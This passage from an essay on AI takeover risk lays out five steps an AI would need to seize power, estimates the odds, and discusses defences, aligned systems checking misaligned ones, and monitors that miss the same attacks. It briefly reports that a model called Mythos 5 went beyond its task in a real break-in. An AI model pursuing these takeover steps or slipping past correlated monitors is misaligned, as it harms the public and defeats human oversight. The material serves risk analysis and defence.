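1. break into many important computer systems;
2. keep its access after defenders notice;
3. turn that access into money, computing power and the ability to act in the physical world;
4. defeat or win over governments, armies and other AI systems;
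5. keep its hardware powered and repaired indefinitely, without relying on people who could refuse.

The hacking tests are mainly evidence about the first step. Mythos 5 went slightly beyond that step in its real break-in, but it wasn't trying to hold on to anything.

The worst cyberattack so far did far less damage than Carlsmith's fourth premise describes, and it gave the attackers no control over anyone. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on computers around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, a hundredth of the trillion dollars in the premise. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its network and rebuilt it in about 10 days.

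If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it has about a 33% chance. The five chances would probably rise together, because a system that surpassed people at persuasion, engineering and strategy as well as hacking would be better at every step. A greater ability to gain power can also strengthen the motive to seek it, since Tarsney finds that near-absolute power would tempt agents with almost any goal.

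Things could go badly without any single system completing the list. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a sudden takeover from harms that build up, as AI slowly weakens economies and political institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Repeated cyberattacks could contribute to this even if no attacker wanted to rule anyone. Testing this argument would mean examining how well societies recover from each attack and whether they recover less fully each time.

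### Stronger defences and rival systems

Defenders can use the same skills. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack and companies install the fix within 20, the companies are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the companies are exposed for 19 days, or for only one if they learn to install fixes in two days. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would make much faster fixes necessary. The need is urgent because, as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users.

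Defences matter more when there are many potential attackers. If 100 independent attempts at a takeover each have a 1% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If better defences cut each attempt's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. It would fall further if people learned from each failure.

A world with many AI systems would also contain more potential defenders. Dung suggested that aligned systems might keep misaligned ones in check, and Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. In their simple model, a superintelligent system has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of keeping everything and otherwise loses everything. If there are many, about 30% will be aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, humanity can expect a guaranteed share of roughly 30% of the world's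 resources. Most people would much prefer the second arrangement.

The advantage shrinks or disappears if the systems fight, if destroying humanity is much easier than protecting it, or if aligning systems makes them weaker (an "alignment tax"). The systems may also fail together, as Amodei fears, because companies train their models in similar ways. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Developers can measure this overlap by planting attacks and comparing which ones monitors from different companies miss.
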